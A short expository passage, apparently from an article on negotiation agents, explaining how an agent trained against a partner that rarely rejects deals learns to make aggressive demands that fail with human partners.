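A different training partner could help even if the reward stayed the same. For an agent rewarded for its own payoff, demanding 30% of Y is worthwhile only if B nearly always accepts. The agent learns to make the demand if its partner always gives in, but if the partner refuses even one time in ten, the agent does better by leaving the 160 intact. Lewis and colleagues' agent had practiced only with a model that rarely rejected deals, while its human partners rejected them far more than one time in ten.
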